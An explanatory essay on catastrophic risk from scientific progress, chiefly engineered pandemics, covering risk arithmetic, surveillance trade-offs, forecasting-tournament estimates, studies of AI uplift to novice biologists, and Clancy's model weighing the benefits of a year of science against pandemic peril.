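Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with a dangerous ability matters so much. Suppose *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small probability *p* of doing so in any given year. The chance that one particular person doesn't is 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the yearly risk is

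1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

When the risk is small, it is roughly *N* × *p*, so ten times as many people means about ten times the risk. The table uses two values of *p* and assumes nothing else changes for a century.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk if *p* is 1 in a million | Risk over a century if *p* is 1 in a million | Risk over a century if *p* is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
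| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 9.5% |

If *p* is one in a million, going from ten people to a million turns a risk that most governments would ignore into a catastrophe that will probably happen within a year, even if no one becomes more likely to cause one. But this result depends on the guess about *p*. If *p* is one in a billion, even a million people would probably get through a century without a catastrophe.

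Airline pilots offer a comparison, since each could kill a planeload of people. Since the early 1980s, investigators have concluded or suspected that perhaps five to eight pilots crashed an airliner on purpose. The profession has averaged very roughly 200,000 people, so the rate is a little under one case per million pilots per year. This is a loose guide at best, because pilots have to pass medical checks and someone willing to kill 150 strangers may not be willing to kill millions.

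The probability *p* is the chance that a person both tries and succeeds, and most people who try will fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits, and some of its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. According to *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017), the cult's anthrax attacks in 1993 failed so completely that the police learned of them only after it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway two years later. Research could raise the risk by giving more people a chance of succeeding and by improving the chances of those who already try.

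People don't act independently, and some are more likely to attack than others. One attack might inspire others, or lead to a crackdown that prevents them. The first ten people with a new ability are likely to be experienced scientists whose colleagues know them well, but the next million will include many people nobody has vetted. In that case *p* would rise with *N*, so the table would understate how fast the risk grows.

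The same arithmetic applies to well-meaning people. Suppose 100 laboratories learn of a dangerous result, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is then 87 percent. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse.

It also shows the limits of moral enhancement, which would work by lowering *p*. When few people have the dangerous ability, halving *p* would roughly halve the risk. But if a million people have it and *p* is one in a million, halving *p* would lower the yearly risk only from 63 to 39 percent.

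Bostrom is more pessimistic. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the danger from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. He assumes that if a technology let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, it would be about equally likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers would then save civilization from devastation only if the full number would have been just enough to cause it. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers only about 8 percent of the range from a million deaths to eight billion.

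### Attack and defense

The arithmetic so far and the urn picture both leave out defense, but one discovery can neutralize the danger from another. A virus that would have killed millions in 1900 may be harmless to people who have a vaccine, and fire is less dangerous in a city with brick walls and a fire brigade. Bostrom accepts this. He describes a vulnerability as opening when a dangerous technology arrives and closing when an affordable protection does, although some dangers may never have one. The longer the gap, the greater the total risk. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the total is about 5 percent over five years and about 40 percent over 50 years.

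Optimists expect the gaps between new threats and defenses against them to be short, because a worse threat gets a stronger response. Governments dealt with the ozone hole, for example, and signed a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this the skeptics' best reply and thinks such responses will keep working in the short term. But responses take time, and new dangers may appear much faster than laws and institutions can change. He adds that a cheap attack need not have a cheap defense.

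Fire is an example of how defence can cost far more than attack but still work. A match costs almost nothing, while the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014. Because of that spending, cities rarely burn down any more. Nielsen thinks something similar might be possible against diseases. He cites a half-serious observation by the researcher Carl Shulman that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common enough, rich societies might be able to protect most of their buildings. But this would take much longer than carrying out an attack, and poorer countries might not be able to afford it.

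Defenses also differ in how well they cope with large numbers of attackers. Suppose a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and every unblocked attempt succeeds. If the police stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk of a successful attack is still 1 percent per year, and over a century it is 63 percent. To keep the risk over a century down to 1 percent, they would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts. Defenses that limit the damage don't have this problem. If the air in most buildings were clean enough to keep any virus from spreading widely, it would matter much less how many people tried to release one.

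It can be hard to know in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Many analysts thought this seemingly defensive technology would make war more likely. The United States would have been freer to attack first because it had less to fear from retaliation, and the Soviet Union might have acted rashly to avoid being left vulnerable.

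Another objection is that a smaller attack would probably come first. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* argues that even an attack that killed a million people would fall far short of a global catastrophe, but would lead governments to impose controls far stricter than those of the war on terror. A much worse attack would then be harder to carry out. So anyone who predicts a catastrophe must assume that terrorists will go from failure to killing hundreds of millions without a smaller success in between, which is possible but not very likely.

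Bostrom's own rough assumptions partly support the objection that a less destructive attack would usually come first and serve as a warning. If a new weapon is about equally likely to kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone, then a first attack would kill fewer than 1.2 billion about four times out of five. But in the remaining fifth of cases, the first attack would devastate civilization, which is a large risk to accept. A warning is also useful only if people can act on it. Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons could do, and the superpowers still built tens of thousands of them. Bostrom adds that if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond.

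### The dangers of surveillance

Because of this shortage of time, Bostrom thinks governments may need to build surveillance systems before they know what they will need them for. He acknowledges the risks. Such a system could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who disagreed with it. A world government could fall under the control of fanatics, with no other country left to show that people could live differently. If their rule lasted forever, it would meet Bostrom's own definition of an existential catastrophe, the kind of loss these measures are meant to prevent.

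Surveillance could also make some vulnerabilities worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that tightly control their own people, and better domestic policing would not stop two governments from fearing each other's first strike. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

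Mistakes would be a serious problem even for an honest government. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, there are about 8,000 in a world of eight billion people. A system that was 99.9 percent accurate would catch nearly all of them, but it would also accuse about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to meet that standard, the system would have to make only a tenth as many false accusations.

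He replies to critics that refusing to build any surveillance system could be even riskier. After a disaster, frightened governments might rush into the worst kind of surveillance, and a more careful system set up in calmer times could make this less likely. For instance, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use the system, and officials might see only the information they needed.

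Nielsen has suggested looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's freedoms as well as their lives. In one early example, encryption can let a company check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what its customers are ordering. Similar ideas might let inspectors verify nuclear warheads without seeing secret designs. But Nielsen says nobody yet understands how to build a whole system this way.

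Bostrom suggests less drastic measures in the meantime, such as tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. These measures would reduce the number of people able to do great harm without requiring surveillance of everyone else. They would work if an attack required something rare, but would be nearly useless if it required only glass, metal and a battery.

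## How large are the dangers, and whose forecasts should be believed?

The arguments so far show that research could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely one is. Much depends on how likely each person with a dangerous ability is to use it. We can't calculate that from past cases, because no engineered pathogen is known to have caused a pandemic. The next best option is to ask people for forecasts. The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

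### The tournament

The institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, mostly from universities, laboratories and think tanks.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument. Finally, everyone could read what the other teams had written and revise once more. Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

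Participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, so the institute offered money for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It also rewarded persuasive arguments and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument among experts and superforecasters changed few minds. At the end, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Both groups thought biology less likely to cause such a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons, according to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

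The forecasts that matter most for biological research are about a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. That is about 80 million people, several times most estimates of Covid-19 deaths.

| Median chance of such a pandemic | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
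| Natural pathogen, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural pathogen, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

These percentages cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show directly whether the danger is rising. Clancy converts them into a hazard rate, which is the chance of a pandemic in a given year if none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is *h* in each of *n* years, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A forecast of *P* for the whole period therefore implies

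*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The experts put the risk of an engineered pandemic at 1.22 percent for the seven years from 2023 to 2030, or 0.18 percent a year. They therefore gave a 98.78 percent chance of reaching 2030 without one, and they gave a 92 percent chance of reaching 2050 without one. Dividing the second number by the first removes the risk before 2030 and leaves a 93.1 percent chance of avoiding an engineered pandemic over the next 20 years, or a risk of 0.35 percent a year.

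| Yearly chance of an engineered pandemic | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

Both groups seem to have expected the danger to rise after 2030 and fall after 2050. The experts' estimates fall steeply partly because many of them thought AI might have transformed the world or ended it well before 2100, which would leave fewer years in which an ordinary pandemic could happen. When Clancy adjusts for this, their rate falls only from 0.41 percent to 0.13 percent.

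Clancy calls the pattern weak evidence, since most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity, so replacing a couple of them could have moved the median a long way. The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. That movement pays a lot of attention to existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did.

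The institute left extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it was worried about information hazards, which are risks from spreading true information. It asked about this in a separate survey after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.01 percent chance of ending humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave them a 1 percent chance. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ by a factor of a hundred on extinction, but only by a factor of about two and a half on a pandemic that kills 80 million people.

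People are not used to thinking about such small probabilities, and their answers can depend on the question's format. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but the tournament did not test this. An effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand, more than the gap between the two groups.

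### Experts or superforecasters?

Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth at about three in four.

One of Clancy's reasons is that people who were good at guessing other participants' forecasts tended to see less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at guessing put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 percent and 32 percent. Clancy thinks people who can predict their opponents' answers have probably understood their arguments. But the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think much as they do, so someone with an unusually high forecast will tend to guess badly even if the forecast is right.

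Clancy also suspects that many experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid or a supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 percent, while the least worried third put it at 0.01 percent. Their views on AI don't obviously explain that difference. Clancy finds it plausible that gloomy people are drawn to studying catastrophes, but he can't think of a reason why people who are too relaxed about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments. This is probably his best argument, but superforecasters prove themselves on events common enough to score, and someone could be very good at forecasting those while being too relaxed about events that happen once in a thousand years.

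His third reason is experts' record in other forecasting studies. In one study, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of development programs several years ahead. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at judging how wrong they might be. In another study, published in 2014, specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.2 attacks, their middle estimates to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. There was apparently one attack, which fits the low estimates best, but if the middle estimates had been right, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

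Clancy wrote this before anyone could score the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and it would also do well on pandemics until one occurred.

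Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon removal. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about carbon removal, which grew slowly. Across three tests of AI's abilities and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI won one in July 2025. For carbon removal, experts expected machines to be taking 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

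People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no connection with how much long-term danger they saw, and this result weakens Clancy's case the most. If pessimism had distorted the high forecasts, one might expect the pessimists to have done worse on the short-term questions too, but they did about as well as the optimists. The scores therefore give no reason to switch to the experts' forecasts either.

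Superforecasters seem to have done worse in more recent forecasts about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

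Todd's comparison is less systematic than the institute's, and it also includes a cautious forecast that proved right. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. This matters here because people would have to act to cause a biological catastrophe, and AI can get much better at tests without changing what people do.

AI programs may soon provide a third source of forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. However, nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, whether they come from people or AI.

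Waiting won't settle the dispute soon. The superforecasters gave the world a 98.5 percent chance of reaching 2050 without an engineered pandemic, and the experts gave it 92 percent. That outcome is therefore only 1.07 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as if the experts are. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident in the superforecasters, as Clancy does, should be 76 percent confident after 27 years without such a pandemic.

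Which group is more likely to be right about extinction also matters less than it seems. Someone who gives three-quarters of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.01 percent and a quarter to the experts' 1 percent gets an average of 0.26 percent, which is 26 times the superforecasters' number. Someone would have to be almost certain that the experts are wrong to use the low forecast when calculating expected harm, and nothing in the tournament or its scoring justifies that much confidence.

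### Does AI make biological attacks easier?

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had little idea how quickly AI would improve at biology. Researchers have since surveyed experts, tested novices on computers and watched novices work in a laboratory to find out whether AI lowers the skill needed for an attack.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent for a scenario in which AI had gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at working out why experiments had failed. Over ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be 3 percent at the lower rate and 14 percent at the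 higher one.

AI now has at least that one ability. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on parts of a difficult test of such problems. Recent AI models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help, about as well as teams of the best virologists. Novices using AI scored 28 percent, which was better than the experts but much worse than the AI alone.

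*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers that test and several others. Novices with only the internet answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly, and novices who also had AI answered more than 17 percent correctly. This is a large improvement, but answering questions on a computer is very different from doing the laboratory work.

The best evidence from real laboratories is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

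With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a slight reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any other resource.

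The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of them overestimated both the novices and AI. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 percent of the people with AI would succeed. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16 percent. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly luck. But it fits Todd's comparison, in which forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but not its effects on the economy. Superforecasters may underestimate how fast AI gains new abilities and still be right to doubt that people will quickly do much with them.

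After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial, 7 percent of novices would succeed with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. Those numbers may be too low. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and found that it had often given bad advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could give better advice, even if they couldn't fix a novice's clumsiness.

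The trial also covered only novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they have laboratory skills and can recognize a wrong answer. It could even let them make things that nobody could make before. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which worked. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and might one day help to treat infections. But the work shows that AI can already design a working genome for a simple virus, at least when experts choose and test the designs.

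OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's safeguards work best while it keeps control of its models. Clancy doubts that anyone can keep people from getting open versions that lack strong protections.

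### Tacit knowledge and the lone attacker

The main reason to think all these risks are lower than they sound predates the AI models. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the difficulty of the work has held back biological weapons more than any shortage of materials. Much of a good laboratory's expertise is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write it down. It tends to belong to a team, and it can disappear when the team breaks up or its members stop talking to each other. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on its biological weapons program, yet it had trouble passing methods from one site to another.

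In a related argument, Abi Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone who has to get through seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, will succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Help with one or two steps hardly changes that, but a little help with every step makes a big difference. If AI raised each chance from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of getting through all seven would rise from 0.8 percent to 21 percent. People can also often retry a step that goes wrong, so the real chance of success may be higher than these figures.

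People who worry about AI largely agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that expertise is the barrier to making biological weapons. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that many past attempts failed because the people involved couldn't get the right expertise, so he worries that almost anyone can now consult an AI that outscores virologists. The disagreement is over how much laboratory knowledge an AI can teach in conversation. The trial suggests that in mid-2025 it could not teach very much, at least to beginners.

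*The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* criticizes the popular picture of a "biohacker" who, alone in a garage, designs a pathogen, produces enough of it and spreads it without falling ill or making the neighbors suspicious. The article calls these powers partly mythical. It also says that bioethicists have used much the same argument about one new technology after another since the 1970s, and that the argument was wrong, or at least premature, each time.

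That is a good reason to doubt the threat from lone amateurs, but amateurs are not the only people who might attack. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Such attacks have been rare, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because the few people who want to commit mass murder seldom know how. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI will give those people the ability. If so, the failures of past terrorists would be a poor guide to the future. But AI does not seem to have done this yet, and the trial is some evidence that it had not started to by the summer of 2025.

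The philosopher David Thorstad challenges a different claim, that biology could plausibly end humanity this century. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he criticizes Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of about a one-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic within a hundred years. That is several times the tournament experts' estimate for extinction and more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Thorstad stresses that killing everyone would be much harder than killing many millions. A pathogen would have to reach isolated islands and remote villages, and kill nearly everyone there, while governments closed borders and frightened people stayed away from each other.

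Thorstad also objects that people who give high estimates have published little evidence for them, and sometimes explain that the details would be information hazards. They may well be sincere, since it would be reckless to publish a convincing plan for killing everyone. But readers can't check their argument without the details, and he thinks those who claim that the risk is high should have to prove it.

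Thorstad seems right that nobody outside a small circle has good grounds for accepting one in 30. But the lack of public evidence for a high estimate doesn't show that the risk is tiny, and we still don't know what number to use instead. The estimates also differ partly because they define the outcome differently. Ord's includes a permanent collapse of civilization, which a pathogen might cause without reaching every village. And Thorstad's doubts about extinction hardly apply to a pandemic that kills 80 million people, for which the tournament's two groups gave much closer estimates.

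### Other new weapons

Pathogens get most of the attention because they can copy themselves. With most other weapons, killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many weapons. Cheap drones that choose their own targets might let a small group kill thousands, but someone would have to build, store and launch each one, which gives the police more chances to notice. A government could make millions of these drones, so it is easier to imagine them in a war or a massacre by a dictator than in an attack by a lone fanatic. Clancy's list of technologies that might destroy humanity also includes nanotechnology and geoengineering, but he considers synthetic biology the most pressing now.

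Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons, though no longer new, were a greater threat to human survival than engineered pathogens. They gave nuclear war a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, about seven times their figure for pathogens. Ord ranked the two in the opposite order. He put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000, and the risk from engineered pandemics about 30 times as high.

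## Do the benefits of another year of science outweigh the expected harm?

Clancy built his economic model to weigh the tournament's forecasts against the benefits of research. He asks whether people would be better off with an extra year of science or with an extra year before engineered pandemics become more likely. In the May 2024 version of the model, the extra year of science is better by a wide margin as long as no pandemic can end civilization. If a pandemic can end civilization, the answer depends mostly on the value of the distant future.

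### A parent's choice

Clancy starts with a simple example. A parent knows that their child will be born just as small groups become able to start engineered pandemics. From then on, everyone has an extra chance *d*, called the peril rate, of dying in one each year. The parent can't stop science for good but can pause it for a year, which would delay the danger by a year.

If science goes ahead, the child spends one more year in danger. If a whole life is worth *U*, the child loses *dU* on average. A child who dies will never have children, so the parent also risks losing a grandchild whose life would have been worth *U*. The total expected loss is 2*dU*.

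Only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take decades to spread around the world. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 percent from then on. He values a year of healthy life at 2 units and a 1 percent rise in income for a year at 0.01 units, so the extra income adds 0.125 percent to the value of the grandchild's life. The grandchild also lives longer. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 percent of that rise, or 0.19 years, which makes the grandchild's life 0.261 percent longer.

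The parent has no reason to prefer either choice when the cost equals the benefits:

2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%

This gives a break-even rate of 0.193 percent, or about 0.2 percent. The parent should pause science if the peril rate is higher than this and let it continue if the rate is lower. At today's population, 0.2 percent would mean about 16 million extra deaths every year.

As long as the benefits last, caring about more generations raises the break-even rate, because each generation gains from the discoveries but the family goes through the extra year of danger only once. The rate is 0.26 percent if the parent also cares about great-grandchildren, and it approaches 0.386 percent as the family line gets longer. Clancy thinks each of the two benefits is probably between half and twice his estimate, so for a parent who looks two generations ahead, the break-even rate is probably between 0.1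 and 0.4 percent.

### From one family to the whole world

The full model compares a future in which science continues as usual with one in which everyone stops doing science for a year and then picks up where they left off, much as in Jones and Summers's calculation. Clancy adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live in each future and subtracts one total from the other.

The comparison is also relevant to speeding up science. Clancy assumes that an extra year of progress from better scientific institutions, as in the example he gave 80,000 Hours, would be worth about as much as an average year of science today.

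| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income growth from new technology | 1% | Half of America's long-run growth of 2% |
| The same growth in the year affected by the pause | 0.75% | How often patents rely on research |
| Health progress lost | About 7 months | Science's 56% share of gains in life expectancy |
| Delay before the pause affects income and health | 74 years | How slowly discoveries become technologies and spread |
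| Start of the time of perils | 15 years after 2023 | The tournament's forecasts |
| Yearly chance that past trends stop being a guide | 2% | Mostly the chance that AI transforms the world |

The estimate that a pause would eliminate a quarter of a year's technological progress is partly guesswork. About a quarter of patents cite scientific articles directly, and Clancy assumes that another half rely on science indirectly. He guesses that a year without science would halve progress from inventions that cite research directly and cut progress from those that rely on it indirectly by a fifth. He expects a permanent halt to do far more damage, because during a short pause engineers could still work through ideas that scientists had published.

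To compare income with health, Clancy needs a measure of welfare. For each year that a person is alive, he uses

*u* = 2 + ln(*y* / *y*<sub>0</sub>)

where *y* is the person's income and *y*<sub>0</sub> is average income today. A year of being dead counts as zero. Because of the logarithm, a 1 percent raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and doubling everyone's income would make a year of life only about 35 percent better. Saving one year of life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. The model is therefore generous to medicine and rather strict with economic growth.

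The long delay between discovery and benefit counts heavily against science. Clancy finds that discoveries take about 20 years to become useful technologies in rich countries. To estimate how long those technologies take to reach the average person, he looks at how far the world lags behind the leading countries. In 2019, for instance, world life expectancy was where America's had been in 1976. The lag is about 48 years for health and 60 for income, and he uses the average, 54. An engineered virus, by contrast, could cross borders in weeks. People would therefore face the extra danger from about year 15 but get the benefits only from year 74. Some benefits would come much sooner, especially in rich countries, so this assumption makes science look worse than it is.

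Clancy uses the term "epistemic regime" for a period in which past trends remain a guide to the future. The regime could end because AI transforms the economy or because a disaster destroys it. He puts the annual chance of transformative AI at 1.6 percent, of some other major break in economic growth at 0.3 percent, and of extinction from causes other than AI at 0.08 percent, for a total of about 2 percent. At this stage of the analysis, he assumes that pausing science would change neither the chance of leaving the regime nor how good life would be afterward, so whatever happens after the regime ends cancels out of the comparison. He weights harms and benefits by the chance that the regime will last until they begin, which is 74 percent for harms that begin in year 15 and 22 percent for benefits that begin in year 74.

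### The result if civilization survives

Clancy uses the tournament participants' forecasts of how likely various pandemics are to estimate the yearly chance that an average person will die in one. He first adjusts the forecasts for the chance that AI or some other disaster ends the present regime before 2100. He then assumes that the danger jumps once, in about 2037 or 2038, and looks for a jump that fits the forecasts. Finally, he assumes an average death toll of 2 percent of people for pandemics that kill between 1 and 10 percent, and 20 percent for those that kill more than 10 percent but not everyone.

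The jump is 0.0021 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.0385 percent for the biosecurity experts. With today's population, that would mean an average of about 170,000 extra deaths a year by the superforecasters' estimate and about three million by the experts'. The experts' figure is about the same as the number of deaths vaccines have prevented each year.

Clancy uses two versions of the model. In the simpler one, the population grows by 0.6 percent a year, and pausing science slightly slows this growth forever, so much of the benefit of science comes from extra people being born. The more realistic version holds births at 130 million a year and makes further health gains increasingly difficult, so the population levels off at about 13 billion.

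| Forecast | Peril rate | Return on science, simpler version | Return on science, realistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

A return of 68 means that spending a dollar on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 68 people who earn $50,000 a year. Clancy prefers the realistic version and puts the return at roughly 60. He estimates that the world spends $357 billion a year on science. At a return of 68, a year of science is therefore worth about as much as 11 days of life for each of the eight billion people on Earth, or more than 240 million years of life in total.

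The break-even rate is 0.1545 percent in the simpler version and 0.1315 percent in the realistic one. Even the lower rate would mean more than ten million extra deaths a year, roughly the estimated toll of Covid-19 in 2021. That rate is more than three times the experts' rate and more than 60 times the superforecasters'. Clancy also considers a case in which the time of perils starts next year unless science pauses. In the simpler version, this assumption lowers the return under the experts' forecasts only from 239 to 227, and the break-even rate from 0.1545 to 0.132 percent.

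The result depends much more on how long the present regime lasts. Clancy's 1.6 percent a year for AI implies a 27.5 percent chance that AI will have transformed the world by 2043, and many people now expect it sooner. If the chance of leaving the regime is 4 percent a year instead of 2, the regime is slightly more likely than not to end within 20 years. Benefits that begin in year 74 then keep only 5 percent of their weight, while harms that begin in year 15 keep 54 percent. In the simpler version, the break-even rate falls to about 0.03 percent. The benefits of science would still easily outweigh the harms on the superforecasters' numbers, but the harms would be greater on the experts', even before counting what later generations would lose through extinction.

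Clancy's comfortable margin over the experts' forecasts therefore exists only if the world stays recognizable for long enough for people to enjoy the benefits. This doesn't mean that people who expect AI to transform the world soon should want less science. Faster science might still help people afterward, and the model doesn't count that benefit.

### Adding extinction

More than half of the experts' peril rate comes from the small chance that a pandemic kills everyone. So the results above already include the deaths of everyone alive at the time, and the loss of their descendants for as long as the present regime would have lasted. They leave out the loss of any later future, which might have included a much better world brought about by AI or some other change.

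To include this loss, Clancy subtracts an extra term from the value of a year of science. Let *e* be the yearly chance of such a pandemic during the time of perils, *p* the 98 percent chance that the present regime lasts another year, and *V* the expected value of everything after the regime ends. The extra term is

*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) × *V*

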